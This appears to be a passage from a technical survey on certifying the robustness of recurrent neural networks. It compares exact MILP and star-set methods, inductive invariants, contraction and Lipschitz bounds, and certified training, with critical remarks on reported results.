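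| Network | Prover | GenBaB's bounds without splitting | GenBaB | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 7 frames, 32 units | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR10, 4 frames, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR10, 4 frames, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

Splitting certifies only 2 to 5 more images on each network. On the digits, the tuned bounds without splitting account for 19 of the 21 images that GenBaB gains over Prover. These bounds relax the sigmoid, the tanh and their product separately, an approach that did badly in Cert-RNN. But they bound the product above and below with blends of two valid planes, and they tune those blends for the final margin.

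Splitting helped much more on vision transformers, image classifiers that contain ReLUs as well as products. On four of them, it raised the number of certified images from 1–11 to 49–72. Splitting only the ReLUs certified almost as many, 47–70. LSTMs contain no ReLUs, so no split in them makes a neuron exact.

Splitting can still produce large gains on networks with smooth activations. On a four-layer feed-forward tanh network, GenBaB raised the certified count from 25 to 49. With six layers, the count rose only from 6 to 10. For two deeper digit networks where splitting added little or nothing, Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds were already too loose on the remaining images. Long unrolled networks are likely to have the same problem.

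GenBaB also gives up one advantage of splitting early. To save time, it updates only the interval of the neuron it has just split and reuses the old intervals everywhere else, so the split neuron's own gap shrinks but the later relaxations stay as wide as before. Lin and Hong recompute every later step, which limits them to a few splits. In the toy model of error growth, the error diverged because later intervals widened, which favours recomputing them on long sequences. Neither paper compares the two strategies on the same recurrent network.

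## The case for not chaining bounds step by step

Splitting tightens a chain of approximations that the verifier has already built, while other researchers try to avoid the chain. Some keep every timestep exact, so no error carries over to the next. Others look for a single bound that holds at every timestep, which a verifier can prove by analysing one step.

### Solving the unrolled network exactly

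In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) represent each timestep exactly. They study agents that use a recurrent network to choose actions based on all their observations so far. Their tool, RNSVerify, unrolls the ReLU network and encodes it as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

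Each ReLU gets a variable $\delta$ that is either 0 or 1. If the pre-activation $v$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, a standard encoding of $h = \max(0, v)$ is

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge v, \qquad h \le u\,\delta, \qquad h \le v - l\,(1 - \delta).$$

The constraints force $h = v$ when $\delta = 1$ and $h = 0$ when $\delta = 0$. If $\delta$ could also take any value in between, they would give the usual relaxation, which allows everything from the ReLU up to the line joining its endpoints. In the toy network that adds up its inputs, the largest rise $h_2 - h_1$ is 4 when $\delta$ can be fractional, but 3, the true maximum, when $\delta$ must be 0 or 1.

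The solver still needs the limits $l$ and $u$, which usually come from bound propagation. Loose limits can't make the answer wrong, so exact methods don't lose certificates to slack accumulated over earlier steps. But the slack can make more neurons look unstable, and each of these needs its own $\delta$, which gives the solver more cases to search and increases computing time.

Akintunde and colleagues tested a network with 16 hidden units, trained to balance a pendulum. They checked whether the pendulum leans no further left than a given angle after $n$ steps. For an angle of π/10, the solver took 0.06 seconds at 2 steps, 2.2 at 4, 14 at 6 and 32 at 7. At 8 steps the time fell to 0.7 seconds, probably because the property had become false. A solver can refute a property by finding one failing run, but it has to rule out every failing run to prove one. The drop comes earlier for smaller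 angles, which fits a pendulum that falls further over time.

The running time also depends on how the network is unrolled. The times above come from a version that carries each raw frame, here two numbers, until the step that uses it. An alternative version multiplies all frames by the input weights at the start, so it carries 16 numbers per frame. It took 693 seconds on the same 8-step question, and its program had 11,130 variables, compared with 4,970 for the first version.

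Part of this size comes from the agent setting, where the verifier must compute an action at every step. Akintunde and colleagues therefore add a new unrolling for each step, whereas a classifier needs only one. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) encode the recurrence more compactly and use bound propagation to fix some of the 0–1 variables in advance. The worst case is still exponential, but they report that their method was faster than earlier work on every instance, by up to a factor of ten.

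### Carrying exact sets forward

A verifier can also compute the exact set of reachable hidden states after each step. This requires a shape that loses nothing under the network's operations. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, use star sets. A star is the set of all vectors

$$z = c + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i \qquad \text{with} \qquad C\alpha \le d,$$

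where $c$ is the centre, the $v_i$ are fixed vectors and the variables $\alpha_i$ must satisfy a list of linear constraints. A zonotope is the special case in which the only constraints are that each variable lies between −1 and 1.

An affine map $z \mapsto Wz + b$ turns the centre into $Wc + b$ and each $v_i$ into $W v_i$. The constraints don't change, so the result is exact. The verifier appends each new frame's variables and constraints to the list.

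A star has to split only at an unstable neuron, where a coordinate can have either sign. The verifier then makes two copies of the star. In one, it adds the constraint that the coordinate is at least zero and changes nothing else. In the other, it adds the opposite constraint and sets the coordinate to zero.

In the toy network, write each input as $x_t = 3\alpha_t$ with $\alpha_t$ between −1 and 1. Step 1 produces two stars: $h_1 = 3\alpha_1$ where $\alpha_1 \ge 0$, and $h_1 = 0$ where $\alpha_1 \le 0$. At step 2 the pre-activation of the first star is $3\alpha_1 + 3\alpha_2$, which can have either sign, so the star splits again. In the half where the sum is positive, the rise is

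$$h_2 - h_1 = 3\alpha_1 + 3\alpha_2 - 3\alpha_1 = 3\alpha_2 \le 3 .$$

Both states use the same $\alpha_1$, so it cancels and the bound is exact. The second star also splits, which makes four. In this network every star splits at every step, so 20 steps produce $2^{20}$ stars, over a million, from one neuron. Many of them describe the same states, since resetting the state to zero erases its history, but the algorithm doesn't merge them. For $n$ hidden units and $T$ steps, there are at most $2^{nT}$ hidden-state stars.

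The method that Tran and colleagues describe as avoiding unrolling doesn't build the large unrolled network, but each star still has variables for every frame so far. With their 40-number frames, a star has 800 variables after 20 steps.

The exact version was tested on a small speaker-recognition network with one recurrent layer, using 25 inputs. For ten of these, a single star was enough at 20 steps, and the analysis took a few hundredths of a second at most. The hardest input needed 3 stars at 5 steps, 34 at 10, 377 at 15 and 4,181 at 20, an average growth of about 62 per cent per step. Its running time rose from 0.05 seconds at 5 steps to 378 at 20, and if it kept growing at that rate, 30 steps would take about 40 hours. On average, the exact version was still about ten times as fast as RNSVerify at 20 steps.

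The approximate version keeps one star. For each unstable neuron it adds a variable for the neuron's output, which may lie anywhere between the ReLU and the line joining its endpoints. This is the ordinary relaxation, so errors can build up again. But the star keeps both lower lines under the ReLU, while back-substitution uses only one lower line or a blend of the two. The star also carries its constraints from one step to the next instead of restarting from a box. The verifier finds each neuron's range by solving linear programs over all the constraints collected so far, and these programs grow with every step. On a network with two recurrent layers of four units, the average time per input rose from 0.07 seconds at 5 steps to 509 seconds at 20. Skipping the linear programs and using rougher ranges cut the 20-step time to 0.43 seconds, but the number of inputs certified at 20 steps fell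 from 21 to 12 out of 25.

Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, followed exact sets over a much longer sequence. Their network has only seven hidden units but runs for 110 steps, of which the first 10 have constant inputs and the other 100 need analysis. It imitates an experiment in which a person watches moving dots and reports whether they drift left or right. Among other properties, they checked whether the network chooses the correct side whenever all the evidence points that way and the strength of the evidence stays within a given range.

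One method represents the reachable states as a union of polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes, and stores both the corners and the faces of each. The verifier can apply a linear map to a polytope just by mapping its corners, and the faces make it easy to cut a polytope where a ReLU's input changes sign. Converting between corners and faces takes a lot of computation.

The table shows how many of 30 evidence ranges each method settled within 100 minutes per range. Zhang and colleagues count a range as easy if interval arithmetic can settle it, and group the rest by the sign of the evidence.

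| Method | Easy (19) | Positive (8) | Negative (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact polytopes with interval checks | 19 | 4 | 0 |
| Merged polytopes, refined when needed | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| Polytopes with invariants | 19 | 8 | 0 |
| Exact stars | 16 | 0 | 3 |
| Approximate stars | 19 | 3 | 3 |

On the positive ranges, the number of pieces grows very quickly. On the negative ranges, each polytope gets too many faces, about 100,000 within the first 15 steps. Stars take half a second on the negative ranges because they never list the faces. So the number of steps an exact method can handle depends on whether the pieces or the faces multiply first, which differs between inputs to the same small network. A harder property, in which one spike of evidence contradicts all the rest, causes both kinds of growth. On that property, exact stars settled 29 of 48 ranges, and polytopes with invariants settled 23.

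Nineteen of the 30 ranges needed nothing better than intervals, even over 100 steps. The length of a sequence alone therefore doesn't decide whether chained bounds fail. (Zhang and colleagues had trained this network to be easy to verify.)

### One bound for every timestep

With the invariants in the table, a verifier doesn't need to work through the sequence step by step. An inductive invariant is a statement about the hidden state that is true at the start and, if true at one step, is also true at the next. Software engineers use such statements to reason about loops. If a verifier proves both conditions, the statement holds at every step of a sequence of any length.

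Jacoby and colleagues build their tool, RnnVerify, on this idea. For each hidden unit with a memory, they guess limits that are linear in time:

$$\alpha_l\,(t-1) \;\le\; h_{t-1} \;\le\; \alpha_u\,(t-1).$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the value that the unit brings into step $t$. It is 0 at the first step, and so are both limits.

Suppose we want to prove that the toy network's state stays below 16 for five steps when the inputs lie between −3 and 3. We need only the upper limit. If we guess $\alpha_u = 3$, the claim is $h_{t-1} \le 3(t-1)$.

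At $t = 1$ the claim is $0 \le 0$, which is true. Now assume it at step $t$. The new state satisfies

$$h_t = \max(0,\ h_{t-1} + x_t) \le 3(t-1) + 3 = 3t ,$$

which is the same claim for the next step. The invariant therefore holds.

To use it, Jacoby and colleagues build a feed-forward network that represents one unspecified moment. They replace the memory with an ordinary input $m$ and add an input $t$ for the time. The verifier then asks whether the output can reach 16 when

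$$-3 \le x \le 3, \qquad 1 \le t \le 5, \qquad m \le 3(t-1).$$

The largest possible output is $12 + 3 = 15$, so the answer is no, which completes the proof. The new network has one more neuron than the original, regardless of sequence length. The induction step is also a question about this network, so an existing feed-forward verifier can answer both questions. RnnVerify uses Marabou, an exact verifier, which introduces no relaxation gap.

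A binary search finds the slope. With $\alpha_u = 2$, the induction fails because an input of 3 takes the state from 0 to 3 at the first step. With $\alpha_u = 4$, the invariant is valid but too weak to prove the property, because it allows an output of $16 + 3 = 19$. Any slope that is at least 3 and less than 3.25 works.

Layers with several units are harder because the slopes depend on each other. Suppose a unit adds its own memory, a second unit's memory and an input of at most 3. If the second memory is always 0, a slope of 8 works for the first unit, since $3 + 8(t-1) \le 8t$. If the second memory can rise to $2(t-1)$, the first unit's new value can reach $3 + 10(t-1)$. At $t = 4$ that is 33, which exceeds the bound of $8 \times 4 = 32$, so the first unit needs a larger slope. RnnVerify finds a consistent set of slopes by solving a mixed-integer program for one layer at a time.

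### What the linear template costs

On the small network that Tran and colleagues later reused, RnnVerify answered a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify ran out of time after 24 hours. Jacoby and colleagues also ran RnnVerify on six larger speaker-recognition networks with 2 to 8 recurrent units per recurrent layer. They tested each network on 25 inputs at every length from 2 to 20 steps, and allowed each number in a frame to change by up to 0.01. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the 2,850 queries, or 67 per cent, and the other 931 were inconclusive. The median time was 5.39 seconds, and the slowest query took 5,701 seconds.

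Each test input was a random vector repeated at every step, not a recording. This suits the method because the same input limits then apply throughout. Jacoby and colleagues explain how to handle limits that change linearly or piecewise linearly with time, but a real recording might need almost as many pieces as it has frames.

The overall figure also combines very different results across networks. RnnVerify proved every query on the two smallest networks, which account for 950 of the 1,919 proofs. On the network with eight recurrent units, it proved all 25 queries at 2 steps, 5 at 3 steps and only 2 at each length from 4 steps on.

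Across all six networks, the number proved falls from 150 of 150 at 2 steps to 90 at 10 and 87 at 20. Jacoby and colleagues attribute the decline to the template, whose linear limits keep widening with $t$ while the neurons' values usually don't grow much. This explains why the number falls, but not why the decline nearly stops after 10 steps.

A network that forgets shows how much a template can lose. Let

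$$h_t = \max\!\big(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}h_{t-1} + x_t\big), \qquad -3 \le x_t \le 3 .$$

The largest possible states are 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, always below 6. Since the first step can produce 3, the slope must be at least 3, and a slope of 3 passes the induction test. The invariant then gives an upper limit of 57 for the memory entering step 20. Passing ordinary intervals from step to step would give the exact limit, just under 6, so the invariant's limit is almost ten times too high.

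This happens in any network, because if a unit can reach the value $a$ after one step, the template has to allow at least $a(t-1)$ at step $t$. Adding a constant term to the template would help, since $h \le 6$ is a valid invariant for the forgetful network, and the constraints would stay linear.

A bound can also be true at every step and still fail the induction. Suppose a second recurrent unit adds up the outputs of the first toy unit, which are at most 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 over five steps. Its value is at most 45 at step 5, and a line with slope 9 covers the true values at every step. Jacoby and colleagues give this slope in their appendix as an invariant. But the line allows the memory entering step 4 to be 27, and adding 12 gives 39, which is above the line's limit of 36 at that step. The induction test passes at all five steps only if the slope is at least 15, which raises the bound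 at step 5 to at least 75.

Separate limits for each unit also form a box around the hidden state, so the wrapping effect returns. Revol's signal filter has no valid invariant of this form, even though its states settle near 14. One step of the filter multiplies the width of any box by at least 2.2 in some coordinate, but a linear template lets widths grow by at most a factor of 2 per step after the first.

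Tran and colleagues ran approximate stars and RnnVerify on the same six networks. The table gives the number of inputs certified out of 25 and the average time per input at 20 steps.

| Recurrent units per layer | Stars: 5 steps | 10 | 20 | RnnVerify: 5 steps | 10 | 20 | Seconds, stars | Seconds, RnnVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 23 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.08 | 4.98 |
| 2 and 2 | 23 | 21 | 9 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 91.68 | 8.31 |
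| 4 | 24 | 24 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 0.13 | 150.75 |
| 4 and 2 | 22 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 14.28 | 14.07 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 21 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 509.02 | 2.61 |
| 8 | 22 | 17 | 17 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10.60 | 14.37 |

On the network with one layer of four units, stars certify all 25 inputs at 20 steps and RnnVerify certifies 12. RnnVerify therefore missed 13 robust inputs because of its template. In the full results for the four larger networks, over all lengths, stars produce 1,666 certificates out of 1,900 and RnnVerify produces 968. (The paper's text gives different totals.) Stars also certify fewer inputs as the sequence grows on the network with two layers of two units, where their count drops from 23 at 5 steps to 9 at 20. The paper's headline speedups of 100 to 5,000 times disappear on some networks at 20 steps. With two layers of four units, stars take almost 200 times as long as RnnVerify.

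RnnVerify's counts are open to a more serious doubt. On the small network, Jacoby and colleagues reported that both RnnVerify and RNSVerify had proved every query, but Tran and colleagues' exact analysis found counterexamples for 12 of the 25 inputs at 20 steps. Part of the conflict may arise because Jacoby and colleagues checked only whether the class with the second-highest score could overtake the winner, while Tran and colleagues checked every class. But when Tran and colleagues raised the radius from 0.01 to 1, RnnVerify still classified all 25 inputs as robust. That is hard to believe and suggests a fault in the software or in the way it encodes the queries. The induction argument is sound, but the 1,919 proofs need independent confirmation.

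### Other invariants and finite automata

Zhang and colleagues use invariants that don't depend on time. They start with a polytope of reachable states and compute where one step takes it. If the image lies inside the polytope, no later state can leave, as long as the input limits stay the same. Otherwise they move the polytope's faces outward until it contains the image, and repeat the check. If the polytope grows to include unsafe states, they start over from a later step. Their network has separate phases for watching and responding, with different inputs, so each phase needs its own invariant.

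For the forgetful network, this search never finishes if it starts from [0, 3] and enlarges the interval just enough at each attempt. The upper limits are 4.5, 5.25, 5.625 and so on, which approach 6 but never reach it. Jumping further, to [0, 7], works because that interval maps into [0, 6.5] and is therefore an invariant. But the jump adds slack, and a bigger one might include unsafe states. For the original toy network, which never forgets, no finite interval works, because an upper limit of $K$ always leads to $K + 3$.

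Hosseini and colleagues show that verifying properties over unlimited time is undecidable in general for the agent systems they study, which include ReLU networks, so no procedure can settle every case. Their 2025 framework therefore combines invariants with two other searches. One unrolls the system for a limited number of steps, and the other looks for runs that return to an earlier state and so repeat forever. A proof by any of these methods covers every possible run.

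*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that doesn't use numerical bounds. It applies to networks that accept or reject strings of symbols, and it learns a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, that imitates the network. A standard algorithm then checks the automaton against the required property. If it finds a string that violates the property, the verifier runs the network on that string. If the network makes the same mistake, the string is a real counterexample. Otherwise, the automaton was wrong, and the string is used to correct it. A loop in the automaton can reveal a family of failures on strings of increasing length.

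When the automaton satisfies the property, however, the method uses random sampling to check that the network accepts nothing the automaton rejects. With an error rate and a failure probability of 5 per cent each, the sampling formula requires 738 random strings. This guarantee only limits how often violations occur among random strings, so it is weaker than a certificate.

More recent work on agents also gives probabilistic answers. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies what share of the hidden states an agent can reach leads to a violation. It proves that computing this share exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, so it uses probabilistic verification.

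## The case for changing the network

The verifiers described so far take the trained network as given. Other researchers think error grows over time because the trained recurrence doesn't damp it, so they would change how the network is designed and trained. The toy model of error growth gives this view some support. With a fixed error per step, the total stayed small when the growth factor was below 1. When the factor was above 1, halving the error per step only delayed failure.

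### Contraction

A network contracts if two hidden states that receive the same inputs move closer together at every step. For a tanh network, one condition on the recurrent weights guarantees this. The spectral norm $\|W_h\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch the Euclidean length of a vector. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so tanh never moves two vectors further apart. Two states $h$ and $h'$ that receive the same frame therefore satisfy

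$$\|h_t - h'_t\|_2 \;\le\; \|W_h (h_{t-1} - h'_{t-1})\|_2 \;\le\; q\,\|h_{t-1} - h'_{t-1}\|_2, \qquad q = \|W_h\|_2 .$$

If $q$ is below 1, the network contracts. The same argument works for ReLU. When an adversary also changes each frame by up to $\varepsilon$ in Euclidean length, every step adds at most $\|W_x\|_2\,\varepsilon$ to the distance, which therefore stays below

$$\frac{\|W_x\|_2\,\varepsilon}{1 - q}.$$

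This limit is the same for a sequence of 20 frames as for one of 2,000.

Requiring a spectral norm below 1 is stricter than a linear system needs. Disturbances in Revol's signal filter eventually die out, even though its spectral norm is about 2.21 and one step can more than double them. But the slopes of activation functions can make such a filter unstable. A spectral norm below 1 keeps the system stable for every combination of slopes between 0 and 1.

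### Why boxes need a different condition

Interval bounds can grow even when the network is contractive. For example, the 45-degree rotation from the discussion of the wrapping effect, multiplied by 0.9, has a spectral norm of 0.9, so true differences shrink by a tenth at every step. But interval propagation encloses each rotated box in an axis-aligned box √2 times as wide, so the computed radius grows by a factor of 0.9 × √2, or about 1.27, per step. After 10 steps from a radius of 1, the true set has a radius of 0.35 and the computed box has a radius of 11.

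Adding a tanh after each turn stops the boxes from growing forever. But from any small starting radius, they still grow towards a radius of about 0.73, even though the true states all converge to zero.

The mismatch arises because interval arithmetic multiplies the radii by $|W_h|$, the matrix of absolute values, a rule that *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives for any linear layer. The matching condition uses the row-sum norm $\|W_h\|_\infty$, which is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. If this norm is below 1, the largest radius shrinks at each step before the new frame adds to it. For a matrix with $n$ rows, the row-sum norm can be $\sqrt{n}$ times the spectral norm. With 64 hidden units, the spectral norm alone therefore guarantees bounded boxes only if it is below 1/8.

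A small spectral norm helps back-substitution more directly. Each step backwards multiplies the coefficient row by $\Lambda W_h$. The relaxation's slopes in $\Lambda$ lie between 0 and 1, so the row shrinks to at most $q$ times its previous length.

| Quantity | What multiplies it at each step | Sufficient condition for damping |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two true states | $W_h$ and the true slopes | $\Vert W_h\Vert_2 < 1$ |
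| Coefficients in back-substitution | $\Lambda W_h$ | $\Vert W_h\Vert_2 < 1$ |
| Interval radii | $\lvert W_h\rvert$ | $\Vert W_h\Vert_\infty < 1$ |

Damped coefficients address only one of the two ways slack grows. The relaxation gaps can still widen with the intervals, and in a ReLU network their feedback can outweigh the damping, as it did in the toy model. In a tanh network the gaps are bounded, so damped coefficients make the total slack level off, though perhaps at a value too high to certify the network.

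### Penalizing the row sums

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) builds the row-sum condition into training. The network is a small state-space model, a recurrent design popular for long sequences. Its state follows a linear rule, $x_t = A x_{t-1} + B u_t$, with no activation function between timesteps. During training, a penalty proportional to $\max(0, \|A\|_\infty - 1)$ lowers the largest row sum whenever it exceeds 1.

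If every number in every word vector may change by $\delta$, the radius of the state's box after $t$ steps is at most

$$\delta\,\|B\|_\infty\,\frac{1 - \|A\|_\infty^t}{1 - \|A\|_\infty}.$$

Thapliyal trained two versions of the network, one with the penalty and one without, to recognize toxic comments. Both were trained on 10,000 online comments, and Thapliyal then tried to certify 600 others at a length of 64 words. The row-sum norm was 0.999 with the penalty and 1.091 without it. Under the formula, the box's radius can reach 62 times one word's contribution with the penalty and about 2,900 times without it. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified comments that each version certified.

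| Radius $\delta$ | With penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2 | 41.0 |
| 0.0002 | 48.6 | 31.0 |
| 0.0005 | 36.9 | 9.7 |
| 0.001 | 25.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.002 | 12.7 | 0 |

Accuracy stayed flat or rose slightly as the penalty increased. But the radii are small. A radius of 0.0001 is less than the typical distance between the vectors of a word and its misspelling, and 0.001 reaches only the closest synonyms.

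Thapliyal goes too far in calling the row-sum condition the exact threshold between networks that one can certify and networks that one can't. The scaled rotation has a row sum of 1.27, yet back-substitution bounds it without any error. Nor do boxes always diverge when a row sum exceeds 1: the matrix with rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5) has a row sum of 1.5, and its boxes stay bounded. (The paper also contradicts itself on the unpenalized model, whose certified share falls to zero by 32 words in one experiment but is still 42 per cent at 64 words in another.)

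Back-substitution would give the exact range of scores for both versions, because the whole classifier is linear. Part of the gain in the table may therefore come from making the network easier to analyze with interval arithmetic rather than more robust. The example also suggests a more radical design change, which is to make the recurrence linear. A linear recurrence adds no relaxation error from one step to the next, so a verifier has to relax only the nonlinear layers outside it. Newer state-space models such as Mamba lose this advantage because their recurrence weights depend on the input, which brings back products of uncertain quantities.

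### One bound over all timesteps

Hamelbeck and Schiffer combine a contracting network with a bound that doesn't use boxes. Their method, RNN-SDP, computes a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. Both changes are Euclidean lengths, and the input consists of all the frames and the initial hidden state.

The method compares two runs of the unrolled network. For one neuron at one step, let $\Delta v$ be the difference between its pre-activations in the two runs, and $\Delta h$ the difference between its outputs. Any line that joins two points on the tanh curve has a slope between 0 and 1, so

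$$\Delta h\,(\Delta v - \Delta h) \ge 0 .$$

Every neuron at every step gives one such inequality. Let $\Delta u$ be the change in the whole input and $\Delta y$ the change in the output. To prove that $\|\Delta y\|^2 \le \rho\,\|\Delta u\|^2$, it is enough to find nonnegative weights $\lambda_{t,r}$ for which

$$\|\Delta y\|^2 - \rho\,\|\Delta u\|^2 + 2\sum_{t,r} \lambda_{t,r}\,\Delta h_{t,r}\,(\Delta v_{t,r} - \Delta h_{t,r}) \;\le\; 0$$

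for all values of the differences. The sum is never negative for a real pair of runs, so dropping it leaves the inequality to be proved.

A single neuron, $y = \tanh(wx)$, shows how this works. With $\rho = w^2$ and a weight of 1, the left side becomes

$$\Delta y^2 - w^2\Delta x^2 + 2\,\Delta y\,(w\,\Delta x - \Delta y) = -(w\,\Delta x - \Delta y)^2 ,$$

which is never positive. So $L = |w|$, and this is exact because tanh has a slope of 1 at zero.

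In a full network, the left side is a quadratic expression in the changes to all frames and hidden states. Requiring it never to be positive puts a condition on a matrix. Finding the smallest $\rho$ that meets this condition is a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem that standard solvers handle, and the constant is $L = \sqrt{\rho}$. The program covers all timesteps at once. The slope limits hold for any pre-activation value, so the method needs no intervals, and approximation error from an early step can't loosen the constraints on a later one.

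Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested this on 100 tanh networks that predict the water levels in three connected tanks from the inflows. They trained the networks on simulated sequences of 100 steps. The loss strongly penalized spectral norms above 1, and training stopped only once the norm was below 1. They computed $L$ for sequence lengths from 1 to 100.

For comparison, they searched for pairs of inputs with the largest ratio of output change to input change. The ratio for any pair is a lower limit on the true constant. Gradient ascent from five starting points found much higher ratios than ten million random pairs did, and the difference grew with length, so gradient ascent is the fair comparison. At length 1, the certified bound was on average less than 1 per cent above the gradient-ascent ratio. This gap widened with length and levelled off at about 30 per cent. Gradient ascent may have missed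 the largest ratios, so the average bound exceeds the average true constant by at most about 30 per cent.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer also tried to tighten the slope limits by restricting the inputs to values between −1 and 1 and passing intervals through the network. This lowered the bound by only 1.1 per cent on average, and by 1.3 per cent for lengths above 50. Tanh is steepest at zero, so an interval that contains zero leaves the upper slope limit at 1. They concluded that the gain didn't justify giving up a bound that holds for all inputs.

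This result is the clearest sign that relaxation error need not compound without limit over 100 steps. It doesn't show how much the semidefinite program contributed, because every network tested had satisfied the contraction condition and nobody ran the step-by-step bounds on the same networks.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

The tank networks predict numbers, not classes. To certify a classifier, one would compute a constant $L_{ij}$ for the difference between the scores of the predicted class $j$ and a rival $i$. If each of $m$ frames may move by $\varepsilon$ in Euclidean length, the whole input moves by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{m}$, and the certificate condition is

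$$F_j(\bar X) - F_i(\bar X) \;>\; L_{ij}\,\varepsilon\sqrt{m} \quad \text{for every } i \ne j.$$

The verifier needs to compute the constant only once for each pair of classes and sequence length. It can then certify each new sequence from the classifier's ordinary scores, with almost no extra computation. If the classifier always starts from the same hidden state, the verifier can also leave changes to that state out of the calculation, which may lower the constant.

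The factor $\sqrt{m}$ offsets much of the benefit of contraction. For a single unit with $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, the Lipschitz constant approaches 2.29 as the sequence grows. The condition above therefore allows the final state to change by 22.9ε over 100 frames and 45.9ε over 400, although the true change never exceeds 10ε. The Lipschitz bound is higher because it must cover an adversary who concentrates the whole perturbation budget in the last few frames, where changes affect the final state most, and a limit on each frame rules that out.

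A single global constant also does not account for where an input lies. If a sequence drives a neuron to a pre-activation of 3, the slope of tanh there is about 0.01, but the global constant still bounds the slope by 1. Linear bounds over local intervals can use the flatter slope. A small constant alone also does not show that a network is robust, since multiplying all output weights by 0.1 divides both the constant and the margins by ten.

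### Training against the bounds

Training can include the verifier's bounds in the loss instead of limiting the weights. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) did this early for text classifiers, including LSTMs. The adversary may replace every word with a similar one, which gives the film reviews in the data a median of $10^{31}$ possible variants, too many for any program to try.

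For each word, the method draws the smallest box around the vectors of all its permitted substitutes and passes these boxes through the network as intervals. For a gate product, it multiplies the endpoints in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest results. The result is an upper bound $u$ on the loss that any combination of substitutions can cause. Training then minimizes

$$(1 - \kappa)\,f + \kappa\,u ,$$

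where $f$ is the ordinary loss. The boxes start at zero size and grow to full size during training, while $\kappa$ rises from zero. A learned layer under the network also rearranges the word vectors so that substitutes fit more neatly into boxes.

Jia and colleagues note that interval bounds are generally loose but much tighter on networks trained to make them small. The scaled rotation suggests why. It has the same spectral norm as a matrix that multiplies each coordinate by 0.9, but its boxes grow by 27 per cent per step, while the other matrix's shrink by 10 per cent. Training on interval bounds favours the second matrix, although both damp real disturbances equally well. Such training therefore reduces both the verifier's error and the network's sensitivity, and it may also remove harmless ways of storing information.

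In *RNN-Guard*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) train on tighter bounds than intervals. Their attacker knows the whole model and may change every number in every word vector by up to $\varepsilon$. They present RNN-Guard as the first certified defence against changes to several frames at once, although POPQORN's bounds already allow every frame to change.

RNN-Guard represents uncertain values with an InterZono, the intersection of two zonotopes. The main one tracks the links between variables, as Cert-RNN does, and the other is a plain box. In the earlier example of tanh on the interval from −4 to 0, the box raises the lower limit of Cert-RNN's output range from −1.54 to −1.00, and the main zonotope keeps the link to the input. On LSTMs, InterZono certified 1.6 to 2.2 times as many reviews as zonotopes alone and took at most about 20 per cent longer. On networks with gated recurrent units,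 a simpler gated cell, the gain was at most 6 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues train the network by adding the worst loss over the output shape to the ordinary loss. The table's figures are percentages of all test reviews, for 32-unit networks classifying short film reviews at a radius of 0.03. "Attack training" means ordinary training on examples that a gradient-based attack has altered. The last two columns show the share of reviews the network still classified correctly under that attack and under a stronger, adaptive one.

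| Network | Training | No attack | Certified | Gradient attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Ordinary | 75.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 6.3 |
| Plain | Attack training | 73.4 | 49.8 | 67.0 | 29.5 |
| Plain | RNN-Guard | 67.6 | 65.3 | 65.7 | 61.4 |
| LSTM | Ordinary | 75.2 | 0.4 | 44.7 | 30.3 |
| LSTM | Attack training | 76.0 | 0.7 | 62.1 | 46.9 |
| LSTM | RNN-Guard | 73.9 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 56.8 |

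Taken at face value, this improvement is far larger than any from better planes or splitting. The same verifier certifies about 65 per cent of the reviews, up from almost none. On the plain network, the certified share is within half a point of the share that survives the gradient attack, so bound error would account for almost none of the failures to certify.

The last column casts doubt on these certificates. The certified share can't be higher than the share that survives an attack of the same size, but on all six of its film-review networks, RNN-Guard certifies more reviews than remain correct under the adaptive attack. On a set of toxic comments, it certifies 76.4 per cent for a plain network with 32 units, but only 36.6 per cent survive the attack. Either the attack made larger changes than the stated radius permits, or some certificates are invalid. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss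 the conflict, so the 65 per cent figure needs an independent check.

Training on these bounds is also slow. One pass over the film reviews took 58 minutes for the small LSTM, compared with 9 seconds for ordinary training. On a larger set of business reviews, one pass for an LSTM with 64 units took almost 15 hours.

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, use a cheaper penalty. They compute a matrix $\mathcal{M}$ whose entries bound how strongly each output of one LSTM cell can respond to each of its inputs, including the previous hidden and cell states:

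$$\left|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\right| \le \mathcal{M}_{ij} \quad \text{for all } x .$$

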